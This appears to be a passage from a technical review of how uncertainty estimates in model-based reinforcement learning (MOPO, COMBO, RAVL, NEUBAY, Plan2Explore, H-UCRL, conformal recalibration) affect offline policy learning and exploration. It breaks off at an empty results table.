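MBPO keeps rollouts short to limit accumulated error, and does not penalize uncertainty. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps, and a learned value function estimates the reward after that point. MBPO is meant for online learning, where new data correct the model, but Yu and colleagues also ran it on the twelve D4RL datasets. It averaged 23.5, compared with 4.1 for Soft Actor-Critic, which has no model. MOPO, which adds an uncertainty penalty to MBPO, averaged 36.7.

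In *MOReL*, an unknown state-action pair gives the agent a reward of −κ and sends it to HALT, a penalty state it can never leave. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But MOReL's average score in its own paper was 64.4, far above MOPO's.

Rollout length may be part of the reason. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL plans up to 500 steps ahead, whereas MOPO usually stops after one to five. MOReL doesn't need a learned value in regions it classes as unknown, because HALT has a fixed value. However, comparisons between papers are rough. Ni and colleagues list MOPO at 70.3 on the same kinds of dataset, almost twice its original score, so a gap between two methods may have little to do with their penalties.

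LOMPO extended the penalty to latent states. The best comparison is in *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which tested LOMPO against a latent version of MBPO without a penalty. In the first task, a simulated walker had to walk using only camera images. On expert data, LOMPO scored 55.6 and latent MBPO 13.2. On medium data, the penalty made no real difference (60.2 with it and 61.7 without). In a second task, a robot arm had to open a door. LOMPO succeeded every time when it learned from a mixture of expert and weaker data, but never when it learned from expert data alone.

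### COMBO drops the estimate

COMBO was a response to doubts about the estimates themselves. The paper argues that uncertainty from deep networks is unreliable and that offline learning doesn't need it. COMBO still trains a dynamics model and generates rollouts, but applies its caution to the value function Q. To the usual training error it adds

β ( E_model[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)] )

The first average is over states and actions from rollouts, and the second is over recorded ones. Minimising this term lowers the values of state-action pairs from rollouts and raises those of recorded pairs, without using an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong. The weight β sets the degree of caution.

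COMBO did better than MOPO on the tasks that required new behaviour. On the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309 and MOPO scored 4,017. In another task, a robot arm had to learn to close a door from recordings that rewarded only opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%.

The evidence that bad uncertainty estimates caused the difference is weak. *COMBO* compares MOPO's estimate with the true model error on the jumping and angled-running tasks, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line. The estimate predicts the error poorly. But a straight-line fit tests whether the estimate has the right size, and an estimate could fail that test while ranking the errors well. Lu and colleagues later found rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.78 for the same formula on other data. The comparison also leaves out ensemble disagreement, which MOPO's formula does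 not use. COMBO averaged 66.8 on the twelve D4RL datasets, just above the 64.4 of MOReL, which relies on ensemble disagreement throughout.

### A failure that survives a perfect model

If model errors were the main problem, a perfect model should remove it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and left everything else unchanged. This reduced the uncertainty, and any penalty for it, to zero. They compared their own method, RAVL, with MOBILE, a leading method that penalises disagreement among the value estimates from its dynamics models. The scores in the table are averaged over three datasets for each robot.

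| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The abstract states that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics, which is fair for Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah.

Short rollouts cause the collapse. As in fitted Q evaluation, the target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), so the learner needs a value for every next state s′. When rollouts run for five steps from recorded states, some states may be unreachable before the fifth step under any policy. They appear in the training data as the end of a rollout but never as the start of a step, so the learner uses their values in targets but never corrects them. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. If the network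 overestimates the value of one, the error spreads backwards to the states before it, and the policy learns to move toward it.

A test of this explanation used a toy world where an agent moves about a plane and the model is exact. With 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes, the value estimates grew without limit and the policy ignored the reward. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

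The rewards in D4RL rollouts are also evidence against model exploitation as the cause. Without any penalty, Q-values on one Walker2d dataset exceeded 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, the model would have to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step to produce such values. It predicted an average of 3.96, the same as the true reward.

RAVL trains several Q networks, ten in most cases, and uses the lowest of their values as the target:

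r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The networks tend to agree on states they were trained on and disagree on edge-of-reach states, so the minimum of their estimates is low there. RAVL still measures uncertainty, but about values instead of dynamics.

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties worked in the past by accident, because uncertainty is usually high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. That overlap explains only part of the penalties' success. Across three datasets, MOPO's penalty had a Pearson correlation of only 0.27 to 0.49 with the spread of RAVL's Q networks. In their image experiments, RAVL did better with an uncertainty penalty on the latent dynamics than without one. They also say that models of the standard benchmark robots are already very accurate, so errors in the dynamics may matter more in other settings.

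Zero is the correctly calibrated uncertainty estimate for a perfect model, but it produced the worst policies in the experiment. Methods like MOBILE needed penalties larger than the true error warranted.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

An untrained value at the end of a rollout does less harm if the rollout is long. Over H steps, the target for the first state is

Σⱼ γʲ r̂ⱼ + γᴴ Q(end of rollout)

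where j runs from 0 to H − 1 and r̂ⱼ is the predicted reward at step j. With γ = 0.99, the final Q-value has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY on this effect. It has no uncertainty penalty and relies mainly on predicted rewards, which makes the accuracy of long rollouts essential.

NEUBAY trains 100 dynamics models and picks one at random for each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from recent events which kind of environment it is in. NEUBAY trains the policy to maximise its average return over the 100 models, whereas *conservative* methods guard against bad cases by penalising or avoiding whatever the data do not cover.

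NEUBAY still uses disagreement to limit rollouts, stopping each one when the disagreement about the next step exceeds the highest value in the recorded data. Most tasks allow episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In almost all of these tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. To keep predictions from exploding over this many steps, each network normalises its hidden features, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step.

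Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest mean score so far on seven of them, and its lead was statistically significant on three. The best conservative methods averaged higher than NEUBAY on every group of tasks: 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL's running and hopping robots, 73.3 against 64.7 on the same robots in a second benchmark, NeoRL, and 28.1 against 21.1 on tasks for a robot hand. The widest gap was in AntMaze, where an ant-like robot must navigate a maze (64.9 against 28.8).

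NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, and on 5 of 7 with better behaviour and a moderate variety of states. On datasets that cover only a narrow range of behaviour, it was among the best on 3 of 15. On one of these, Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8, but adding a suitable penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8. In the mazes, adding a penalty lowered the score even further.

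The ablations changed one setting at a time:

| Change | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 models, no penalty, stop above maximum disagreement) | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Stop above the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
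| Stop above the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Stopping rollouts earlier did more damage than any other change, so a stricter safety threshold made the policy worse. The value estimates in the failed runs were also far too high. Both results fit the explanation by Sims and colleagues, because stopping earlier makes more of the target depend on untrained values.

Some of the differences may be too large, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the default version, using trials in the true environment, and then kept those settings for the other versions. They also didn't test thresholds above the maximum, so the table doesn't show what would happen without a stopping rule.

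### Predictable collisions

Uncertainty about the next state is different from physical danger, since a model can be certain that a robot is about to hit a wall. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) measured how weakly the two can be related.

In Wang's simulation, a robot drives to a goal across a 10 m × 10 m arena, past eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses them with lidar, which measures distances in 32 directions. At each step, a planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps each and minimises the final distance to the goal plus λ times a risk signal. Wang tried four risk signals on the same 200 episodes: ensemble disagreement, the shortest lidar distance along the planned path, the predicted time until an obstacle comes too close, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

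| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Trained collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Over about 50,000 states, disagreement between the models had a Pearson correlation of 0.108 with closeness to an obstacle, and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Wang attributes this to obstacles becoming predictable once the robot has seen them, whereas the models disagree more in open areas where they have little data. All the models passed a standard calibration test, so poor calibration was not the cause.

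Wang's conclusion that disagreement is "anti-correlated with safety" in this setting goes too far. The overall correlation is weak but positive, and disagreement separated collisions from safe states slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. The rise in collision rate from 26% to 34% amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes. Wang reports no significance test for this rise, and a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08.

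The comparison was also uneven, because the lidar signal uses the observed positions of the obstacles and disagreement has no direct access to them. The collision predictor's reported AUROC of 0.97 is hard to explain, because its inputs are the robot's own position, velocity and action, while the obstacles move to new random positions in every episode.

More importantly, only the uncertainty term could steer the planner away from obstacles. With λ = 0, its cost function includes the distance to the goal and a small penalty for large actions, but no penalty for collisions. MOPO, by contrast, subtracts uncertainty from a predicted reward that should already penalize crashing. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty cannot replace a penalty for danger, but not whether it helps when the planner has one. Wang adds that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results when the agent can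 observe the whole state and the dynamics are smooth.

### How much calibration matters for returns

The most direct test of a better estimate is in the appendix to the MOPO paper, where Yu and colleagues replaced the estimated uncertainty with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator. This gives the penalty a perfect ranking and the right relative size at every state. The return rose by 9% on HalfCheetah's mixed data, from 6,406 to 6,984, but fell by 5% on the jumping task, from 4,017 to 3,819. Both changes are small compared with the effect of removing the penalty on the jumping task.

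These results cover only two tasks, and a better λ for the true error might have raised its scores. The true error also differs somewhat from G, the quantity in the theory, which measures how much a wrong prediction changes future reward. With the true error as the penalty, a large error in a coordinate that hardly affects the reward would still incur a large penalty.

Scaling the penalty weight λ is equivalent to scaling every uncertainty, so tests of different weights also show how agents respond to estimates that are wrong by a constant factor. In NEUBAY, raising the weight from 0.04 to 0.2 changed the average score on the D4RL robots from 79.8 to 80.4. A further 25-fold increase lowered it to 57.4. On average, agents can apparently tolerate estimates that are wrong by a small constant factor. Individual systems can be more sensitive, as the trials of λ on ANYmal D showed.

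A stopping rule like NEUBAY's, which takes its threshold from the recorded data, only needs disagreement to rank predictions well by error near that threshold. In a test on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.80.

These experiments show large gains from some form of caution and small, inconsistent gains from more accurate error estimates. They provide little evidence about miscalibration that varies from one region to another. A clean test would change only how the penalty varies between states, keeping the model, the ranking and the average penalty fixed, but none of these studies included one.

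## What does a wrong estimate do to exploration?

An exploring agent adds uncertainty to its reward instead of subtracting it, so it heads for the places a penalised policy avoids. It then retrains the model on the data it collects there. Offline learning doesn't collect new data, so the same error in an uncertainty estimate has different consequences in the two settings.

| Error in the estimate | Offline, with a penalty | Online, with a bonus |
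|---|---|---|
| Too high in some region | The policy avoids the region, and no data arrive to correct the estimate | The agent goes there, collects data, and the estimate falls |
| Too low in some region | The policy may exploit the model there, and no data arrive | The agent has little reason to go there, so the estimate may stay wrong |

Suppose a robot can explore ten regions. It always visits the one with the highest estimated uncertainty, and each visit halves that region's estimate. The correct starting estimate is 8 for every region. If one region starts at 64 instead, the robot makes three extra visits there before treating it like the others. If that region starts at 1, the robot first visits each of the other nine three times, so it reaches the region after 27 visits instead of within the first ten.

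In this example, underestimating the uncertainty of a region does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor, but it only delays the robot's visit. The robot never visits the region if the estimated uncertainty there is zero, which happens when all the members of an ensemble make the same prediction, or if the estimate for some other region never falls.

### Plan2Explore, step by step

*Plan2Explore* showed in 2020 that an agent could explore from camera images using only disagreement as its reward. As *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* describes, it starts with a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

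1. Train a world model on all the images collected so far.
2. Train the five small networks that estimate uncertainty, each of which predicts the next image's 1,024 encoder features.
3. Train an exploration policy on rollouts in the world model, with the disagreement among the five networks as its reward.
4. Run that policy in the environment and add the new images to the data.

When someone later specifies a task, the agent trains a reward predictor on its recordings and trains a new policy inside the same world model. It can do this without further trials.

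Step 3 is the main difference from earlier "curiosity" methods, which rewarded an agent for the model's prediction error. Computing that error requires the true outcome, so the agent learns that a place was surprising only after it has been there. The agent can compute disagreement without the true outcome, so its policy can look for disagreement many steps ahead in a rollout. On eight tasks, after a million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice, Plan2Explore averaged 644 points, compared with 259 for a version that looked only one step beyond the recorded states.

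The reward has a justification in information theory. Let w be the unknown parameters of the best model and h the next image features. The information that h is expected to provide about w is

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about h, and the second is the randomness that would remain if w were known. Plan2Explore gives all five networks the same fixed variance, which makes the second term constant. The information gain then depends only on how far apart the networks' means are, and the variance of those means serves as a simple substitute for it.

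The main test used 20 simulated tasks, three seeds and 3.5 million steps. Plan2Explore averaged 564 without seeing a reward during exploration, compared with 489 for a curiosity method and 342 for random actions. Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout, averaged 695. Some tasks needed directed exploration. In one, a simulated cheetah scored 784 at running after training on Plan2Explore's data, compared with 0.8 after training on random data.

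Many tasks were exceptions to the average result. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, three of which involve a robotic finger turning an object. Curiosity did better than Plan2Explore on eight. With three seeds, chance could explain the smaller differences.

The developers also multiplied the disagreement by 10,000 because this improved performance in some environments. The factor does not change which exploration policy is best, but it can change how well a network with fixed training settings learns that policy.

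### The noisy television

If a maze contains a television that shows random pictures, an agent rewarded for prediction error may stay in front of the screen forever, because no amount of data makes the next picture predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, proposed using disagreement between networks as a solution. Networks that minimise squared error all learn the average of the possible outcomes, so with enough data their predictions converge even when the outcome is random. If the outcome has variance s² and each network has learned from n samples, the expected squared error never drops below s², but the variance between the networks' predictions is only about s²/n. With s² = 1, a hundred samples reduce the disagreement to about 0.01.

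The simplest test used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze, the agent could change the channel on a television to show a new random image. Agents driven by disagreement and by prediction error found the goal about equally well without the television, but the disagreement agent did better when the television was there. The disagreement agent also did better on Atari games that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of taking the one the agent had chosen.

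The argument depends on having enough samples of the same situation, which may not happen in high dimensions. A random picture that results from one step is part of the input at the next, so each new picture may put the networks in a situation they have never seen. In the linear model that Young analysed, training on n random inputs reduces disagreement about a random input by an average fraction of n/d, where d is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a hundred random pictures would reduce it by only 10%. An encoder that discarded the picture would prevent this problem, but training an encoder to reconstruct images favours keeping the picture. The maze experiment does not resolve whether disagreement persists, because its results show how well the agents found the goal, not how disagreement near the television changed.

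Disagreement can also overstate how much an agent would learn in a noisy place. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, show that for Gaussian noise the information gained in one step is at most

½ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ² / s²)

where σⱼ² is the epistemic variance of coordinate j and s² is the variance of the noise. Take one coordinate with an epistemic variance of 0.01. The limit is 2.3 if the noise variance is 0.0001, and 0.005 if the noise variance is 1. Plan2Explore would give both situations the same reward, although a single observation could teach the agent over 400 times as much in the quiet one.

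Another version of the problem affects methods that compare whole predicted trajectories. Two trajectories can drift apart because of noise, or because the system is unstable, as with a pole balanced upright. Sukhija and colleagues therefore consider such methods suitable only for deterministic systems.

Disagreement vanishes at the noisy television even though the networks' predictions are still wrong. This lets an explorer ignore noise, but disagreement can also shrink when a network is too small to fit the dynamics, as in the Acrobot experiment by Abbas and colleagues. The explorer would then leave the region as if it had nothing more to learn there. That is sensible if the network can't improve, but a larger network could have used the data.

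### Optimism with a guarantee

Some exploration methods provably lead the agent to do well eventually. They follow *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means the agent acts as if the best outcome compatible with its data will occur. The agent then either gets that outcome or collects data that rule it out.

The proofs bound the *regret*, which is the best policy's return minus the agent's, summed over all episodes. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

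Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, state the necessary assumption about uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₜ(s, a)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(s, a)

must hold in every coordinate, for all states and actions and in all episodes t. Here f is the true dynamics without noise, μₜ the model's mean prediction, σₜ its epistemic standard deviation, and βₜ a multiplier. They call a model that satisfies this "calibrated", but the condition differs from the calibration measured on ANYmal D. An interval that is far too wide still satisfies it, whereas a single state with too narrow an interval violates it, even if average coverage is perfect.

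Their method, H-UCRL, searches for the best combination of a policy and a plausible model. It writes every plausible prediction as

μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s)

where each coordinate of η lies between −1 and 1, and the product is taken coordinate by coordinate. The planner chooses η as if it were an extra set of motors that could push the next state anywhere inside the interval. This turns optimistic exploration into ordinary planning, but the number of actions grows by the number of state coordinates. For ANYmal D it would rise from 12 to 57.

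*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses a version that takes less compute, which draws random values of η and keeps the one that leads to the highest reward. The best draw becomes less optimistic as the number of state coordinates grows. If the reward rises equally with every coordinate, the best of 100 draws reaches about 87% of the possible optimism with two coordinates, but only 22% with 45. With many coordinates, the agent would therefore explore too little even if σ were exactly right.

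OPAX (Sukhija et al., 2023) uses the same extra controls but has no task. It chooses plans that maximize the sum of the logarithms in the information formula above, with the aim of learning the dynamics everywhere the robot can go.

*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra controls. It plans with the mean prediction and maximises the sum of r + λ‖σ‖ over the rollout. This is MOPO's penalised reward with the uncertainty term added instead of subtracted, and a similar proof shows that, if λ is large enough, a policy's return with the bonus is an upper bound on its true return.

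All three methods have proofs for the case where the dynamics model is a Gaussian process. The regret of H-UCRL and SOMBRL grows more slowly than the number of episodes for common kernels. OPAX's epistemic uncertainty converges to zero at every state the robot can reach, if the kernel belongs to a suitable class. The proofs also assume that the true dynamics are among the functions the kernel describes, which is doubtful for a robot whose feet hit the floor.

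These guarantees are weak in high dimensions even when every assumption holds. SOMBRL's bound on regret after N episodes is proportional to Γ^(3/2) √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn. For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ grows like (log N)^(d+1), where d is the total number of state and action dimensions. With all constants set to 1, the bound on average regret per episode falls below 1 after about 10³⁴ episodes for a cart-pole and about 10⁸⁸³ for a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 actions. Real learning may be much faster than this worst-case bound, for reasons the bound doesn't capture.

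### When the interval is too narrow

The guarantee fails abruptly when the intervals are too narrow. Suppose plan A is known to return 5, while plan B would return 8 but the model predicts 2. A correct interval extends 7 above that prediction, which gives B an optimistic value of 9, so the agent tries B and discovers that it is better.

If the stated interval is half as wide as it should be, B's optimistic value is 5.5 and the agent still tries B. If it is a third as wide, the value is 4.3 and the agent chooses A. Playing A provides no data about B, so if nothing else changes, the agent loses 3 in every episode. If the interval is three times too wide, the agent tries B at once and, at worst, wastes some trials on a bad plan.

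Multiplying β by three fixes the example, but no single β works when the factor varies between states, just as no single penalty weight λ does. No β helps where σ is zero and the prediction is wrong.

Neural ensembles provide a mean and a spread but no proof that any particular β is large enough. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are "not calibrated in general" and suggest recalibrating them. Recalibration on recorded data can check the intervals only at states similar to those the agent has visited, but the assumption covers all states. RWM-U's intervals were far too narrow even for one-step predictions, although part of its error may be noise, which the assumption does not cover.

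When OPAX was tested with neural ensembles on a pendulum, the largest disagreement at reachable states fell as the agent explored. Sukhija and colleagues describe this as empirical convergence of the epistemic uncertainty. Unless the calibration assumption held for the ensemble, this doesn't show that the model's errors also became small. Their tests on later tasks are better evidence that the model improved, because a planner used it to control the robots successfully.

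### What optimism gained in practice

The H-UCRL experiments used five-member ensembles and five random seeds. In one task, a pendulum had to swing upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using its motor. Without the penalty, ordinary planning worked as well as H-UCRL because random movements were enough to find the solution. With the highest penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded. On two robot-arm tasks with a smoother reward, all methods did equally well.

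OPAX's largest test used a 58-dimensional state describing a robot arm and four blocks. Over three seeds, its model was as useful for picking up, throwing and flipping blocks as the models from the best competing methods. Its optimistic planner therefore had no clear advantage in this test over exploring with the mean prediction.

SOMBRL's results follow a similar pattern, with five seeds per task. It solved sparse-reward versions of small tasks where planning without a bonus failed, and it worked on the 67-dimensional humanoid. For tasks with images, SOMBRL added Plan2Explore's disagreement to Dreamer's reward. It matched plain Dreamer on most tasks and beat it at spinning an object with a finger and at the Atari game *Venture*, in which Dreamer never earned a reward. With a penalty for large actions, Dreamer failed on two tasks that the version with the bonus learned.

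They also taught a real radio-controlled car to drift into a parking space in 20 trials. Without the bonus, the same learning method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. Those failures are a serious consequence of too little exploration, but setting the bonus to zero is a much cruder error than getting its size somewhat wrong.

### Novel but useless

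Even an accurate estimate can lead an agent to explore things that do not matter. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) ran Plan2Explore on Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with drawers, buttons and blocks, and the agent mostly stretched its arm. This may be because the arm occupies more of the image than a block does, so its movements change more of the latent state over which Plan2Explore averages disagreement, but the experiment did not test this.

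SENSEI adds a reward for interesting situations, computed by a small network trained to reproduce GPT-4's choices about which of two images was more interesting. The agent mainly seeks interesting states, and once it reaches one it gives more weight to disagreement.

SENSEI touched most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore over three seeds and a million steps. It also did better over ten seeds in MiniHack, a dungeon game where the agent has to find a key and open a door or chest. World models from SENSEI's exploration helped a new agent learn these tasks faster, while those from Plan2Explore were not consistently better than starting from scratch.

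The comparison favours SENSEI somewhat, because the images shown to GPT-4 came from an earlier run of Plan2Explore, which took 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. Disagreement was still necessary. Without it, the agent carried the key to the chest and stayed there, because standing at the chest already counted as interesting and opening it ended the episode.

### Caution in the model, curiosity outside it

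Online agents can use one uncertainty estimate as both a penalty and a bonus. COPlanner, a method from 2023, penalises uncertainty when it generates rollouts for training the policy and rewards it when choosing actions in the real environment. The policy then avoids learning from predictions that are probably wrong, while the agent collects the data that would correct them.

This arrangement handles overestimates of uncertainty well, because the real agent visits the places that the rollouts avoid. It also handles underestimates where the model predicts too much reward, because the policy goes there and the lower observed reward corrects the model. But if the model underestimates both its uncertainty and the reward in a region, neither the penalty nor the bonus gives the agent a reason to go there, so it can discover the mistake only by chance.

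*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* describes HiP3, which explores by choosing among a pool of optimistic and pessimistic policies. A linear model predicts how much reward each policy will earn in the current state, and HiP3 adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried in similar states. This requires estimating uncertainty about only a handful of policies instead of the whole next state, which is much easier. But the agent can choose only among behaviours already in the pool.

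### Is exploration more tolerant of bad estimates?

Overestimating uncertainty should harm exploration less than it harms planning with a penalty, because exploration collects new data that reduce the estimates. Multiplying every estimate by the same constant makes no difference when uncertainty is the only reward, but it does when the agent must weigh uncertainty against another reward. SOMBRL adjusts λ automatically during training, and Sancaktar and colleagues found that SENSEI's switching rule was less sensitive to its settings than fixed weights for the two rewards.

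The experiments by Curi and colleagues suggest that exploration also depends on what a method requires of its ensemble. H-UCRL needs only intervals for one step at a time. *Thompson sampling* picks one plausible model for a whole episode and plans as if it were true, so every model in its ensemble must be plausible along entire trajectories. With similar ensembles, H-UCRL explored well and Thompson sampling often did not. Curi and colleagues conclude that their one-step intervals were probably adequate, but they infer this from the returns rather than from measured coverage.

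Exploration may also be less tolerant of wrong estimates. An explorer deliberately goes where data are scarce, and Vakalis found almost no correlation between disagreement and error when a simulated cheetah took random actions. A policy trained on rollouts that drift back to familiar states, like those Berger and colleagues studied, would also underestimate how much it could learn from a long trajectory through unfamiliar states.

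Plan2Explore, H-UCRL and SOMBRL succeeded with uncalibrated ensembles, so such ensembles can direct exploration usefully. These results are weaker evidence that exploration works despite wrong estimates, because many of the tasks needed little directed exploration, and none of the studies deliberately made the estimate too low in one region to test whether the agent would still reach it. Such a failure would not show up in the agent's own records either, since they contain no prediction errors from places it never visited.

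## Which repairs work, and under what conditions?

No single repair fixes every fault in an uncertainty estimate. A correction fitted to recorded data can give the estimate the right size near those data, and so can a better training loss. Neither can detect that a floor has become slippery if the model's input hasn't changed. Comparing each prediction with the next sensor readings can detect it, but only after the step is over.

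### Recalibration on held-out data

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) added one stage to the usual learning loop. After each round of data collection, the agent holds out some of its recorded transitions, trains the dynamics model on the rest, and then uses the held-out transitions to learn how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

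For one state coordinate, let F(y) be the probability the model assigns to outcomes no larger than y. If the model is calibrated, F(y) is at most 0.9 for 90% of the true outcomes. Recalibration fits a smooth curve R(p) to the share of held-out outcomes for which F(y) is at most p, then replaces F(y) with R(F(y)).

If the errors are Gaussian and the model's standard deviation is half what it should be, the model's 90th percentile lies only 0.64 true standard deviations above the mean. 74% of outcomes fall below it, so R(0.9) = 0.74. The corrected 90th percentile is the model's original 99.5th percentile.

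Malik and colleagues added this correction to a version of PETS, refitting it after every trial. On HalfCheetah, the agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method had needed. In a simulation of stock ordering based on sales from a supermarket chain in Ecuador, recalibration reduced the total of wasted and missing items from 20,506 to 16,793, an improvement of 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%.

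These gains are larger than those from replacing MOPO's estimate with the true error, but they may not come from better uncertainty estimates alone. A recalibrator can also move the centre of a prediction, because R(0.5) need not equal 0.5. Malik and colleagues report that their recalibrated cart-pole model was more accurate as well as better calibrated, so more accurate predictions may also have helped the planner.

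The method applies the same curve R in every state, so if the uncertainty estimate is too small on stairs and too large on flat ground, R can only correct the average. Malik and colleagues also treat each state coordinate separately and say that exactly recalibrating a joint distribution is computationally intractable.

For discrete states, a calibrated model provably gives the correct average value of a policy, provided it is calibrated over the states that this policy visits. Data from an older policy cannot establish that. Online learning eases the problem because every trial provides new data for the next correction. An offline agent must keep the correction it started with, such as the per-horizon factors that Singh fitted to the ANYmal D recordings.

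Those factors may be of little use on other recordings. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) ran the released RWM-U model on six million simulated steps of ANYmal D, recorded while a policy improved from random movement. The model did no better than always predicting the average state, so rescaling its error bars would not make its predictions useful.

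### Conformal prediction, and what a planner does to it

*Conformal prediction* also uses held-out data, but it provides a guarantee without assuming that errors are Gaussian. The engineer gives each of n held-out predictions a score, such as the distance between the predicted and true states, and sorts the scores. To cover a share 1 − α of new outcomes, the engineer sets the limit q at the score in position

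⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 held-out predictions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The true next state will then lie within a distance q of the prediction with a probability of at least 90%.

The guarantee requires the old scores and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A score can also cover more than one step. If each score is the largest error in a rollout, for instance, the limit applies to the whole rollout.

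A planner breaks exchangeability by changing which states the robot visits. Suppose that 95% of recorded steps are in familiar states, where the limit covers 93.7% of errors, and 5% are in unfamiliar states, where it covers 20%. Overall coverage is 90%. If a new policy puts the robot in unfamiliar states half the time, coverage falls to 57%, although neither the model nor the robot has changed.

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted return makes prediction intervals unreliable for that plan, even when every candidate stays close to the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, a 90% interval extends 16 points on either side of each predicted return. The highest prediction is typically 32 points too high, so the interval for the plan the robot carries out almost never contains the true return, even though the intervals for 90% of the plans do.

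*Adaptive conformal inference* does without exchangeability by adjusting the limit as outcomes arrive. Let errₜ be 1 if the error at step t exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. The method then updates its working value of α,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ν(α − errₜ)

where ν is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval. Whatever the data, the share of misses over T steps differs from the target α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + ν)/(νT).

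With the settings that Cao and Bansal used on a robot arm, α = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, this bound is 17/T. After 100 steps, the guarantee allows misses on as many as 37% of steps. Getting that limit within two percentage points of the 20% target takes 850 steps, or nearly a minute at the arm's 15 steps per second. The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so all the misses could fall in the few seconds when the robot is in danger.

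### One well-calibrated model instead of an ensemble

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, questioned whether offline learning needs an ensemble at all. Their alternative is an *autoregressive* model, which predicts the coordinates of the next state one after another and uses each prediction as an input to the next:

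p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′₁ | s, a) · p(s′₂ | s′₁, s, a) · p(s′₃ | s′₁, s′₂, s, a) · …

This lets the model learn how coordinates depend on each other. For example, if a state contains both the sine and the cosine of an angle, one nearly determines the other, but a PETS-style network treats their errors as independent.

They trained both kinds of model on the Hopper datasets and learned policies with MOPO. For the single autoregressive model, the penalty was its own predicted standard deviation. For the ensemble, they also chose the best of three penalty formulas. The table gives the calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and the policy's score on the D4RL scale. Each pair of numbers lists the autoregressive model first.

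| Hopper dataset | Calibration error, 1 step | Calibration error, 10 steps | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
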